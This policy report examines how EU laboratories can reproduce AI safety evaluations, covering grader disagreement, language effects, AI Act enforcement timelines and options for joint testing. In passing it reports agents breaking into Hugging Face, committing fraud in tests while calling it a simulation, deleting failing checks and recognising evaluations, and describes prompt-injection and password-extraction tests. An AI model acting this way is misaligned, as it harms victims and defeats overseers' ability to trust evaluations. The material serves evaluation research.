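Two laboratories may not have tested the same model. A developer can release a new version between the tests, and the companies that host open models may compress them to save money or may limit how much text they can process. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that the Network published under its new name, warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities with different hosts. A model's answers can also vary at a "temperature" of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, for example because of how the host processes requests in batches.

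### The AI Office's hacking tests

The AI Office ran the hacking tests in July 2025 with two other members, the British and Australian institutes, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They tested agents (models that use tools and take many steps on their own) on 40 tasks from a set called Cybench and 79 from an easier set called Intercode. Each task required the agent to find a hidden piece of text, usually by getting past some kind of protection.

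In the standard set-up described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), each agent had ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Harder task set | By far the largest effect: one model, "E", solved 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench |
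| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | E's average score on Intercode fell by 39%; the other model, "F", hardly changed |
| Token budget doubled | Almost no extra successes |
| One tool removed | Slightly lower scores; agents often found a way round |
| Different reasoning instructions | No significant effect overall |

The report's key findings identify F as the model sensitive to temperature, but its detailed results indicate that it was E, so the key findings are probably mistaken. In either case, two laboratories that chose different temperatures could get the same result for one model and different results for the other.

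How laboratories count attempts matters even more. F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others. If an agent solves a task in two out of ten attempts, a laboratory that averages the attempts records 20%, and one that counts any success records 100%. Counting any success suits hacking tests, because an attacker can keep trying, while averaging suits the CV tool, which normally scores each applicant only once. In this exercise, five attempts reduced the uncertainty about as much as ten.

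Errors in the test materials, not the models, caused some failures. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of F's or E's ten attempts at the task to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of E's failed attempts and 40% of F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but a laboratory that repaired the files first would probably have reported higher scores for the same models.

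### Who grades the answers

Maths problems have one correct answer, but someone has to judge whether an answer about forged documents is unsafe. Laboratories increasingly use a second language model to make this judgement, because people can't read tens of thousands of answers.

The exercise in early 2025 compared the two methods. Singapore sent Mistral Large and Gemma 2 requests about privacy, copyright, violent crime and non-violent crime, as well as attempts to trick the models into ignoring their instructions. Both people at the participating institutes and a third model graded the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and the automated grader disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French. In French, most of the disagreements were about whether an answer counted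 as a refusal, and the French institute found 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable.

The automated grader often gave too much weight to a warning at the start of an answer. In one French test, the model had instructions not to reveal the password "Delta012". It refused, but added that the password was not "Delta012". The grader accepted the answer as a refusal even though it contained the password.

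Human reviewers are not fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and the same reviewer sometimes changed a verdict on a second reading. An English and a French reviewer judged similar answers about disabling copyright protection differently, because only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to be of practical use. Some reviewers could also see the automated verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. In the next exercise, the institutes kept the human and automated verdicts separate.

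Grading became harder when the institutes tested agents for fraud and data leaks, because graders had to judge a whole series of actions. Depending on the language, people disagreed with one automated grader on 15–36% of tasks and with another on 23–41%. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people generally counted it as a failure, but an automated grader sometimes counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished.

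The institutes may also have calculated percentages differently. In the same report, the Canadian team gives one model's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and the French team gives it as 60%. Seah and colleagues do not explain the difference. One team may have left out tasks that nobody could grade, since removing eight of the 156 tasks would account for it.

A laboratory can partly correct for a lenient grader by having people check a random sample of the answers it accepted. In the invented example, A's automated grader accepted 258 answers. If people read 60 of these and find four unsafe, the laboratory can estimate that the grader missed about 17 in total (4 / 60 × 258). That raises A's count from 42 to 59, the number B found in the same answers. The correction is rough, because with such a small sample the true number missed could plausibly be between 7 and 41. But it requires people to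 read only 60 answers, and it would have shown A that its 14% was probably too low.

### Twenty-four official languages

The EU has 24 official languages, but the two exercises that compared safety across languages included only two of them, English and French. In early 2025, the two models tested gave acceptable answers in 85.1% and 73.7% of cases on average, and the results in all languages were within about 10–15% of those in English.

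The French average differed from the English average by only about one point. But in French, both models did 6 to 8 points better on one set of questions about private information and 8 to 10 points worse at resisting manipulated instructions. A laboratory that reported only the average would miss both differences. Differences between languages can be much larger. The Japanese institute found that such manipulation succeeded against one model in 63.7% of tests in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

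The agent tests showed no consistent pattern across languages. One model passed fewer tasks in French than in English, while the other passed 35% in French and 24% in English. An authority in Vilnius therefore can't work out how safe a chatbot is in Lithuanian from its English score, or even from its English and French scores together.

Evidence from 2026 covers more European languages. *Schützen* (2026) collected 47,736 answers each in German and Bulgarian from 12 models per language, or nearly 4,000 answers per model in each language. If 18% of a model's answers in one language were unsafe, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a test of 300 answers. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) uses a safety test set in 12 European languages, which covers at most half of the EU's official languages.

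In October, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) published seven sets of safety, conversation and maths tests in 11 languages (*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*). The open models they tested refused harmful requests inconsistently across languages and reasoned much worse in languages with little training data. Language differences are therefore still a problem for recent tests, though these results do not show how the leading closed models behave.

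Some apparent differences between languages come from the translation. In the early 2025 exercise, an English request asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy". The Malay request sounded more innocent, so the model received a different test. Local law can also change the meaning of a correctly translated request. The Canadian team pointed out that a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a copyright test in Canada, where the poem's protection had expired.

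*BabelSafe* (2026) avoids some of this by starting from regional regulations and writing the test questions directly in each language. These questions are probably closer to what people in each country ask, but they make countries harder to compare, because a lower score in Greek may only mean that the Greek questions were harder. The EU could use a common set of carefully translated questions for comparison and add local ones for each language.

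Checking 24 languages would take time but is feasible. A chatbot that answered all 699 requests from the early 2025 exercise in every official language would produce 16,776 answers. If two people each spent two minutes reading every answer, they would need about 1,120 hours in total, or 28 working weeks. Finding two qualified people for each language, including Maltese and Irish, would be harder.

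### Repeatability, reproducibility and proficiency testing

Measurement specialists use "repeatability" to mean how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same method and equipment within a short time. They use "reproducibility" to mean how closely results agree when different laboratories run the test. When Paskov and colleagues call for "reproducibility" in model evaluations, they also mean much of what measurement specialists call repeatability.

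If laboratory A repeats its test four times and gets between 13% and 15% unsafe answers, while laboratory B gets between 21% and 23%, each has good repeatability but reproducibility between them is poor. More runs will make each laboratory's figure more precise but won't bring the two figures closer together. The joint exercises of 2025 provide little evidence on repeatability, because most of the language results came from a single run.

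In a proficiency test, an organiser checks laboratories by giving them all the same item and comparing their results with a reference value they do not know. Laboratories that analyse blood or drinking water routinely take part in such tests. Suppose the reference value for a chatbot is 15% unsafe answers, and the organiser accepts a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between laboratories. Laboratory A's result of 14% gets a score of (14 − 15) / 2, or −0.5, and Laboratory B's 22% gets +3.5. Under a common rule, a score between −2 and +2 is satisfactory, and a laboratory that scores beyond −3 or +3 must find out what went wrong.

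Comparing laboratories only with each other would be less useful. If each of the 27 member states had one, there would be 351 pairs to compare. Even if all the laboratories worked perfectly, about 18 of these pairs would differ by chance at the usual 5% significance level. When two laboratories disagree, the comparison also does not show which of them is wrong.

The Network's exercises resembled proficiency tests but had no reference value for the safety of a model. An organiser could create one with a reference model, a fixed copy of an open model whose behaviour is known. For example, it could build a CV-scoring tool that always deducts five points from women's CVs and ask every laboratory to measure the gap between men's and women's scores. A laboratory that found no gap would have a problem with its testing. The organiser would have to change the fault from time to time so that laboratories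 could not learn what to look for.

Laboratories could also run a reference model before each real test, much as a technician checks scales with a known weight. If the model's score has changed since the last check, a software update may have changed the test. NAAIMES recommends a similar check, in which laboratories compare their first results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. Published scores are a less reliable reference, because the developer may have chosen the settings that suit its model best. A laboratory that measures an old open model correctly may still be poor at testing the newest agents.

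Common protocols address the causes of disagreement before a test begins. The EU supported this early on, when the AI Office and the UK coordinated a statement on risk assessment that named reproducibility as one of six essential aspects (European Commission, *Fostering global AI safety*, 2024). In December 2025 the Network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator (UKTN, *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements*, 2025). Members met in San Diego that month to discuss automated tests, according to NIST (2026), the US standards institute.

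The guidance that followed in July 2026 tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, run several trials per question and check automated graders against human graders. They should keep full records of the model's answers and the grader's verdicts, along with the model version, host, settings and test code. With these records, A and B could have found their grading problem in an afternoon.

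NAAIMES wants the grading to be the same in every comparison but allows the prompts and settings to differ, depending on the purpose. If evaluators want to know what a model can do at its best, they may need a different prompt for each model. A European protocol could therefore require two runs. In the first, every laboratory would use identical settings, to check whether they get the same result. In the second, each would try to get the best performance out of the model and record how it did so.

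The guidance mostly covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, trials with people and the interpretation of results, and it refers evaluators elsewhere for problems specific to agents. The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise under its new name, but it plans to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

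### When laboratories agree on a wrong result

Common protocols can also lead every laboratory to make the same mistake. If a model was trained on the test questions, all 27 laboratories may measure the same excellent score, and they will overestimate the model's abilities. The test sets from the early 2025 exercise are in a public online repository, so developers may have trained newer models on them, perhaps unintentionally.

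Keeping the questions secret prevents this but makes results harder to check. In an article summarised by UK AISI, the Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding sensitive material, such as questions about biology or hacking. European laboratories could share these questions among themselves under strict security.

Weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out what a model can do, can lead laboratories to agree on a score that is too low. In the 2024 reading test, prompts alone moved the score by more than nine points. If all three institutes had used the UK's basic prompt, they would probably have agreed on a score of around 73 and never noticed that the model could reach 83. This hardly matters for a reading test, but in a hacking test it could lead everyone to underestimate a danger.

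Trying many prompts can also inflate a score if testers choose the prompt that happens to work best on the final questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends developing prompts on one set of questions and reporting the result from a separate set.

A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. In the July 2025 exercise, agents were sometimes better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in files when the text was in Farsi. The Canadian team suspected that the agents followed Farsi instructions less well, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The same could happen in the EU's smaller languages, so a good safety score in Estonian or Maltese should come with a test of how well the model performs ordinary tasks in that language.

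The hardest case is a model that recognises the test. One agent in the fraud tests created a fake identity and applied for a US social security number, then described its work as an exercise and urged responsible use of "such simulations". Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other. These agents may have behaved worse than they would in real use because they treated the task as having no consequences. Another model might behave better because it detects signs that it is being watched. Either way, every laboratory using the same artificial test would get the same misleading result.

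Counting such remarks gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. NAAIMES describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem. Models may also look for a way round the task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. The guidance lists simpler examples, such as searching for answers online or deleting checks that their work would fail.

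Testers can make a test harder to recognise by using realistic tasks and tools. They can also run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. If a chatbot gives 14% unsafe answers without such signs and 9% when the instructions mention an evaluation (invented figures), its behaviour depends on them. The 14% could still be too low, because the model may have noticed subtler signs. For the CV tool, 2,000 CVs with the same layout and invented employers would be easy to recognise as a test. Real CVs from applicants who agreed to take part would be harder to recognise, and could show whether the tool treats people the same way outside the laboratory.

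## From a test result to action in 27 countries

When the Lithuanian regulator from the 2028 example tests the CV tool, it finds that applicants with women's names get lower scores. The small company behind the tool sells it in all 27 member states, but the regulator can ban it only in Lithuania. Articles 79 to 81 of the AI Act set out how the regulator's finding can take effect in the other 26 countries. These articles have applied since 2 August 2026, but until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, authorities can use them only against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules.

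### From a national order to an EU-wide ban

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority must evaluate an AI system if it has "sufficient reason" to believe that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must check the system against all the Act's requirements, not only the one that aroused suspicion, but it has no deadline for finishing the evaluation. Discrimination affects fundamental rights, so the regulator must also inform Lithuania's equality body and cooperate with it.

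If the tool fails, the regulator orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it within at most 15 working days. The company must correct every copy it has sold in the EU, so a cooperative company would solve the problem in all 27 countries without a decision from Brussels. The company might simply delete names before the CVs go to the language model, but the model could still infer an applicant's sex from other details, such as membership of a women's football team, so the regulator would need to test the corrected tool too.

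If the company does too little, the regulator must ban or restrict the tool in Lithuania and notify the Commission and the other member states. The notice must describe the fault, the risk and the company's arguments. According to the fuller copy of *Article 79* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the notice must also indicate the type of cause, such as a failure to meet the high-risk requirements or a flaw in a harmonised standard.

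The other authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the Act treats the Lithuanian measure as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the tool as well. If an authority objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults the regulator and the company and decides whether the measure is justified. The European Commission's *Article 81* gives it six months from the Lithuanian notice, so an objection on the last day would leave it about three months.

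| Step | Time limit | Day reached: high-risk system | Day reached: prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company comments on the planned order | Normally at least 10 working days | 14 | 14 |
| Company corrects the system | At most 15 working days | 35 | 35 |
| National ban and notice to other states | "Without undue delay" | 35 | 35 |
| Objections | 3 months, or 30 days for prohibited practices | 127 | 65 |
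| Commission decision | 6 months from the notice, or 60 days | 219 | 95 |
| Restrictions in the other countries | "Without undue delay" | 219 | 95 |

The longest path takes 14 + 21 + 184 = 219 days, counting six months as 184 days and assuming no public holidays or delays between steps. The first 14 days come from Article 18 of the older market surveillance law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. If the company also gets 10 working days to comment on the ban, the total could rise to 233 days. Neither total includes the evaluation, which could take months.

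Other countries do not have to wait for the Commission. Under Article 11 of the same law, authorities presume that a product is non-compliant once an authority in another member state has found it to be, unless their own investigation shows otherwise. Finland could open its own case as soon as it learns of the Lithuanian decision, and would start with a strong argument. But the presumption does not oblige Finland to ban the tool, and an authority with few staff may prefer to wait.

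The rule on silence has a similar weakness. An authority without testers can hardly repeat the name-swapping test within three months, so its silence may mean that it agrees or that it did not check the result. If a Finnish laboratory repeats the test, finds no difference and objects, the Commission has to choose between two results, and Article 81 does not require it to order a third test.

If a company has followed a harmonised standard and the standard is flawed, the Commission must start the procedure for restricting or withdrawing the standard's citation in the Official Journal. One test in Lithuania could therefore lead to the loss of the presumption of conformity for every company that relied on the same clause.

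Article 80 covers companies that claim their product is not high-risk, for example because it only sorts CVs into a database. The authority checks that claim. If the claim is wrong and the company does not correct the system, the same notice and objection periods apply. Under Article 82, an authority can order measures against a high-risk system that meets all the requirements but is still dangerous. The Commission reviews those measures too, but without a fixed deadline.

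For the chatbot in the same example, the AI Office would make a single decision for the whole EU. Under the amending regulation, the Office must notify the authorities of the countries concerned before it restricts or withdraws a system, but those authorities have no three-month period in which to object.

### When harm has already happened

The authority has a deadline to act after a serious incident, but not after a bad test result. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if somebody died, and within two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days.

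The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* that serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A CV tool that has marked down real women has probably caused such an incident, but a laboratory test with invented CVs has not, because nobody lost a job. The seven-day limit therefore applies only after people have been harmed, and an authority that finds the fault earlier has no deadline.

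Article 73 also helps testers by preserving evidence. The provider must inform the authorities before it changes a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes of an incident. Otherwise the regulator might test a different system from the one that caused the harm.

National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, even if they have taken no action. They do this through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, which passes warnings to the other member states. A second database, ICSMS, holds authorities' test reports and the measures they have taken, so a Finnish official could look up the Lithuanian test there. The EU built both systems for physical products such as toys, which an entry can identify by batch number. An entry for the CV tool would also need the software versions and test settings.

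Providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision report instead to the Office, which must forward the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a chatbot from a company based in Dublin harms people in Vilnius, the Irish authority will receive the report, but the Lithuanian authority has no express right to it.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft almost two months late (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and does not appear to have adopted a final version. The draft leaves out incidents with general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025).

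### A finding about the model

The regulator might instead find that the language model behind the CV tool can help people attack hospital networks. Only the Commission can act against the model's developer. Under Article 88, the regulator can ask the Commission to act, but only where this is necessary for the regulator's own tasks. The four-month deadline for replies does not cover such requests.

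The regulator can also ask the scientific panel for help with its market surveillance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the regulator to explain why it needs the experts. The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete request, taking into account the panel's workload and whether all member states have fair access to the panel, and must give reasons if it refuses. If the Office agrees, the Commission appoints one expert to lead the task and two to contribute.

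Member states may have to pay for this help. Since July 2026 the Act has set their fee at the rate the Commission pays the experts. If three experts each worked ten days at an assumed €500 a day, Lithuania would pay €15,000, about a tenth of the yearly cost of employing a specialist. The fee is therefore unlikely to deter many authorities. The number of experts limits the help more than the fee does, because 60 people with other jobs have to serve 27 countries and the AI Office.

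The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being classified as a model with systemic risk. A national authority has no right to demand an alert, but experts who help with its case could propose one.

An alert needs votes from at least half the panel's members plus one, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. It must inform the AI Board before acting. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert, and the implementing regulation does not require it to give reasons.

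Issuing an alert under these rules is harder than it looks. If a third of its members agree, the panel can ask the Commission to obtain documents from a developer, but only the lead expert and the two contributors may read them. The other 28 members needed for a majority would have to vote on evidence they had not seen. The Commission also pays experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid.

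There appears to be no public record of any alert as of early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the panel has issued none, because the implementing regulation does not expressly require it to publish alerts. The panel's October warnings about laboratory security came up in a meeting with Virkkunen, and reports of that meeting do not mention a formal alert.

The Commission has no overall deadline for acting on an alert or a national request. In the Hugging Face case, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's replies 143 days after the break-in became public. A decision to restrict a model would take effect across the EU without a round of national objections, so most of the delay comes before the decision.

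### What authorities may share

*Article 78* requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, security interests and classified information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the aim is "trustful and constructive cooperation", because companies and foreign authorities will share less if they expect a leak.

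Confidentiality does not override the duty to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Lithuanian regulator can therefore tell its Finnish counterpart that the tool gives women lower scores, and explain how the difference was measured, even if the tool's instructions to the language model are a trade secret. The Finnish regulator can repeat the test on a working copy of the tool without those instructions, though it may need them to find the cause.

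Authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for, which could make results harder to check. If the regulator closes its case and deletes the tool's answers, a Finnish laboratory that gets a different result a year later cannot compare the two sets of answers. The regulator could reduce this problem by stating from the start that one purpose of the data is to let other authorities check the result.

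Stricter rules apply to certain systems that police, border and asylum authorities use, such as face recognition. Before disclosing information that would endanger security, an authority must consult the authority that supplied it and the one that uses the system. Authorities may not exchange sensitive operational data from police work. If the police developed the system themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises, and only staff with security clearance may read it.

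The market surveillance authority must inform equality bodies and other rights-protection authorities when an evaluation reveals a risk to fundamental rights or a provider reports an incident involving those rights. These bodies can also request documents from it, and since July 2026 they can require accessible language and a machine-readable format. But a Finnish equality body has to send its request to the Finnish market surveillance authority, which may have only a summary of the Lithuanian test.

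The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. This may not cover the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models but is not a regulator.

### Findings that are dangerous to share

Some test results could help people cause the harm they describe. If a national cybersecurity agency discovers a sequence of requests that makes a chatbot write working attacks on water plants, anyone who obtains its report can use the method. An attacker might use a detailed report on a model's biological abilities to learn which model to ask and which steps it can help with.

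Each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak. Suppose each organisation that holds the method has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the developer closes the gap. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, with three recipients and about 42% with 27. The 2% figure is invented, but sending every finding to every authority would clearly be a bad default.

The two kinds of finding also differ in how long they stay dangerous to publish. A developer can often block an attack method on its own servers, and publishing the method then does little harm. But a developer cannot remove a dangerous biological ability from copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the details may have to stay secret for years.

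EU law gives member states considerable freedom to withhold such findings. The Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each state alone, and another treaty article lets a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The organisations best equipped to test for cyberattacks or weapons are often part of national security services. France's ANSSI, one of the four organisations behind INESIA, reports to the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. A telecoms regulator could share nearly everything it finds, but it would probably never discover something as sensitive as a new way to attack a water plant.

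The scientific panel has the same difficulty. Its experts must follow the EU's rules on classified information, and up to a fifth of them may come from countries other than EU members, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. If only five members had the necessary clearance, they could understand the danger but not show 26 colleagues why they should vote for an alert.

Even if a state shares a secret finding, the Commission needs its own evaluation before it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. But the AI Office can use the finding to decide which model and which ability to test, and save weeks of searching.

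### Sharing in tiers

Authorities could handle both ordinary and dangerous findings by deciding in advance who gets which details. The Act does not set out such a system, but one with four tiers could look like this:

| Tier | Who has access | CV tool | Attack method or biological capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Version, fault, measures taken, company's reply | A general description, normally after a fix |
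| Authorities | Market surveillance authorities, the Commission, relevant fundamental rights bodies | Test method, sample size, scores, uncertainty | Model and version, type and severity of risk, confidence in the result |
| Testers | AI Office evaluators and laboratories that will repeat the test | All CVs and answers, settings, necessary company documents | Test design and scores, without the dangerous steps |
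| Cleared specialists | A few named people, including the developer's security staff | Nothing | The working attack or the biological details |

The company behind the CV tool would get enough examples to find the fault, but not the whole set of CVs, because with all of them it could adjust the tool to pass the next test. The developer of a dangerous model needs to see more, because its security staff can hardly block an attack they have not seen.

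Every finding in the two most restricted tiers should produce an entry for authorities at the same time. Otherwise a Lithuanian hospital might go on using a model that French officials already know to be dangerous. Attackers who saw an entry listing "severe cyber risk" beside a model's name would still learn where to look. But even without knowing how the attack works, authorities could warn hospitals to restrict the model's access to their networks.

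Secret test results should also have a review date. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to repair a fault before they publish it. The same period would suit most attack methods, while a biological finding might need a review every year. Without a fixed date, an agency has little reason to spend time declassifying old results.

The AI Office could reassure authorities that receive only a summary by sending one or two security-cleared evaluators to the laboratory to watch the test being repeated. The evaluators would report only whether it gave the same result. Market surveillance authorities could adopt these arrangements under the present confidentiality rules. A national security agency would take part only if its government wanted it to.

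### Speed and the company's right to reply

Delay would harm job applicants. If the CV tool scores 1,000 women a day in the other 26 countries, it will score 184,000 between the Lithuanian notice and the last day for the Commission's decision. Some will be turned down for jobs they should have got, and a later ban will not give them those jobs.

A mistaken ban also does damage, because a company that sells only one product may not survive several months without sales. Mistakes are possible even when laboratories are competent, since two of them can measure different things. The company normally has the right to comment before an authority acts, but in urgent cases the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The authority must give its exact grounds and explain how to appeal. The company can challenge a national ban in a national court and a Commission decision in the EU's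 courts. Such cases often take more than a year, and the ban normally stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

A company's access to the AI Office's file excludes confidential information and the Office's correspondence with national authorities, but the Office may still disclose and use whatever it needs to prove an infringement. If its proof is a dangerous attack method, the Office may have to either reveal the method or build the case on other evidence. This should be rarer than it sounds, because a developer normally has to see the attack to block it. The problem would be greater for a small company that uses another developer's model and has no cleared staff.

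Cutting the hearing would save only 14 of the 219 days, and the hearing is the authority's best chance to learn that it tested an old version or misread the settings. The wait for the Commission takes up to 184 days. If the Lithuanian notice came with full test records, a second laboratory could repeat the name-swapping test within a few weeks, and the Commission could decide within 60 days, the limit that already applies to prohibited practices. The whole process would then take 95 days, and the company would keep its right to reply.

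## Four ways to organise joint testing

If a French laboratory finds that a language model can help people attack hospital networks, someone has to repeat the test, judge the danger and decide what the developer must do. The EU could leave the testing to national institutes that accept each other's reports, enlarge the AI Office until it can do the testing itself, set up a separate agency, or place EU teams inside companies while they develop their models.

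In July, Galgóczy's *Még idén egyeztetnek az uniós tagállamok az AI-ról* (2026) reported that EU national leaders would hold their first separate summit on AI. They met in Dublin on 13 November to discuss how Europe could build its own AI industry responsibly. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton took part, according to Euronews' *Dublini csúcson vitatják az uniós vezetők az AI-ipar erősítését* (2026). On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister promoted a plan for EU safety teams on arriving at a ministers' meeting in Brussels.

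EU officials have mostly defended the present law. In October they insisted that the AI Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of fines or bans, as Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports. Normally only the Commission can propose EU laws, so this position puts designs that need new legislation at a disadvantage.

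### National institutes that accept each other's reports

In a network, France's INESIA could test the model's hacking skills, and the other 26 countries would rely on its report. According to Uuk, Virkkunen came close to this idea in the autumn when she called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. But countries can cooperate without accepting each other's test results.

Thurnherr and colleagues worked out more of the details in 2025, for the AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. Their options included mutual recognition of results, regular meetings to interpret results, and consistent rules for accrediting test developers. They suggested that both sides interpret the results separately where a method is uncertain. A European network would need the same exception. Its members could accept one institute's score on a routine set of questions, but two institutes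 should read the records of a hacking test before anyone relies on it.

The current Act allows a voluntary network. Market surveillance authorities can already investigate high-risk systems together and build on each other's findings. However, national institutes cannot demand access to general-purpose models, because only the Commission enforces the rules on those models. They would need the developer's consent, unless the Commission appointed their specialists as independent experts for one of its own evaluations. A duty to accept another institute's report on a model would need new legislation.

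A network can draw on specialists in their current jobs, including those in national security services who may not want to move to Brussels. Developers would also find it hard to influence several institutes at once. A government might still want its own institute to be lenient with a company it has spent years promoting, so no country should be the only one to test its own developers' models. For example, Germany could lead the tests of Mistral's models, and France could lead the tests of a German company's models.

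Disagreements would slow the network down. Even on a school maths test, the British, American and Singaporean institutes had to work out why their scores differed. If the Finnish institute rejected a French finding about attacks on hospitals, neither institute could overrule the other. The Commission would have to decide which one to believe, and it would need its own evaluators to do that.

### A stronger AI Office

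The AI Office could do much of this work under its existing powers if its safety unit had more than 40 or so people. Axel Voss, who belongs to the same German party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, has called for a much larger staff. In their open letter, The Future Society and others also urge the Commission to use its powers in full. According to Uuk, the signatories want it to go beyond information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

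The Commission's advisers also want more public testing. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement of 16 November 2026 by the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics, recommends that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it and of non-European actors. It favours letting lower-risk applications progress faster, with stronger testing for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Publishing a model's weights, for example, is difficult to reverse because nobody can recall the copies. The recommendation is compatible with either a separate agency or a larger AI Office.

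The main objection to this design is that the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and promotes European AI. In September 2025, according to press reports, the Commission postponed a fine on Google over online advertising after its trade commissioner objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days, but even a few days' delay could matter with a dangerous model. The AI Office could limit political pressure by committing to publish a summary of every test by a fixed date, whatever the Commission decides to do about the model.

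More staff would not close the gap before release, and recruitment would take time, but the Office would need no new law to begin.

### A separate agency and the limits on its powers

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an independent AI Office with its own legal personality. The final Act put the Office inside the Commission instead. A separate agency would have its own budget, a director with a fixed term and probably a board of member state representatives. It would be further from trade negotiations than an office inside the Commission, although governments could still pursue their own interests through the board.

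An AI agency would also take years to set up. The Commission proposed an EU authority against money laundering in July 2021, and it won't start supervising financial companies directly until 2028. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in January 2027 would begin supervising developers in mid-2033.

Case law limits what such an agency could decide. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a predecessor of the Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, contested its bill, and in 1958 the Court of Justice ruled in its favour. Under the *Meroni* judgment, an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if courts can review their use against objective criteria, but not a discretion so wide that the recipient makes policy.

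The Court applied this rule more generously in 2014. The UK had challenged the power of an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, to restrict short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The Court upheld the power because the legislators had set strict limits on it. The agency could act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It also had to consult other bodies and review its measures at least every three months.

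Suppose a new law let an AI agency suspend a model for three months if the model breaks into a simulated hospital network in more than 10% of attempts and no other authority has acted. This power would resemble the one over short selling. A power to stop any model whose risks the agency considers unacceptable would be much closer to what *Meroni* forbids. The precise rule is more likely to survive a legal challenge, but a threshold written for today's models may be of little use in a year. The Commission could update the threshold in secondary legislation, which the agency would then apply.

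Alternatively, the agency could run the tests and leave the decision to the Commission. The EU's Single Resolution Board, an agency that deals with failing banks, works this way. The Board draws up a plan for the bank, and the Commission normally has 24 hours to endorse it or object. In June 2017 both approved the plan for Spain's Banco Popular in a single night. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that the Board's plan gets its legal force from the Commission's endorsement. Separating testers from decision-makers therefore need not add much delay, provided the law sets a short deadline.

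*Meroni* does not prevent the EU from strengthening the AI Office, because the Act gives the powers over models to the Commission, and the Office is part of the Commission.

### Hungary's plan for teams inside the companies

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper that proposes a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to Bede (2026), the experts would join companies' work on the most advanced AI while it is still being developed and tested. They would assess the risks and could intervene if necessary, even slowing or stopping development of models they judged too risky.

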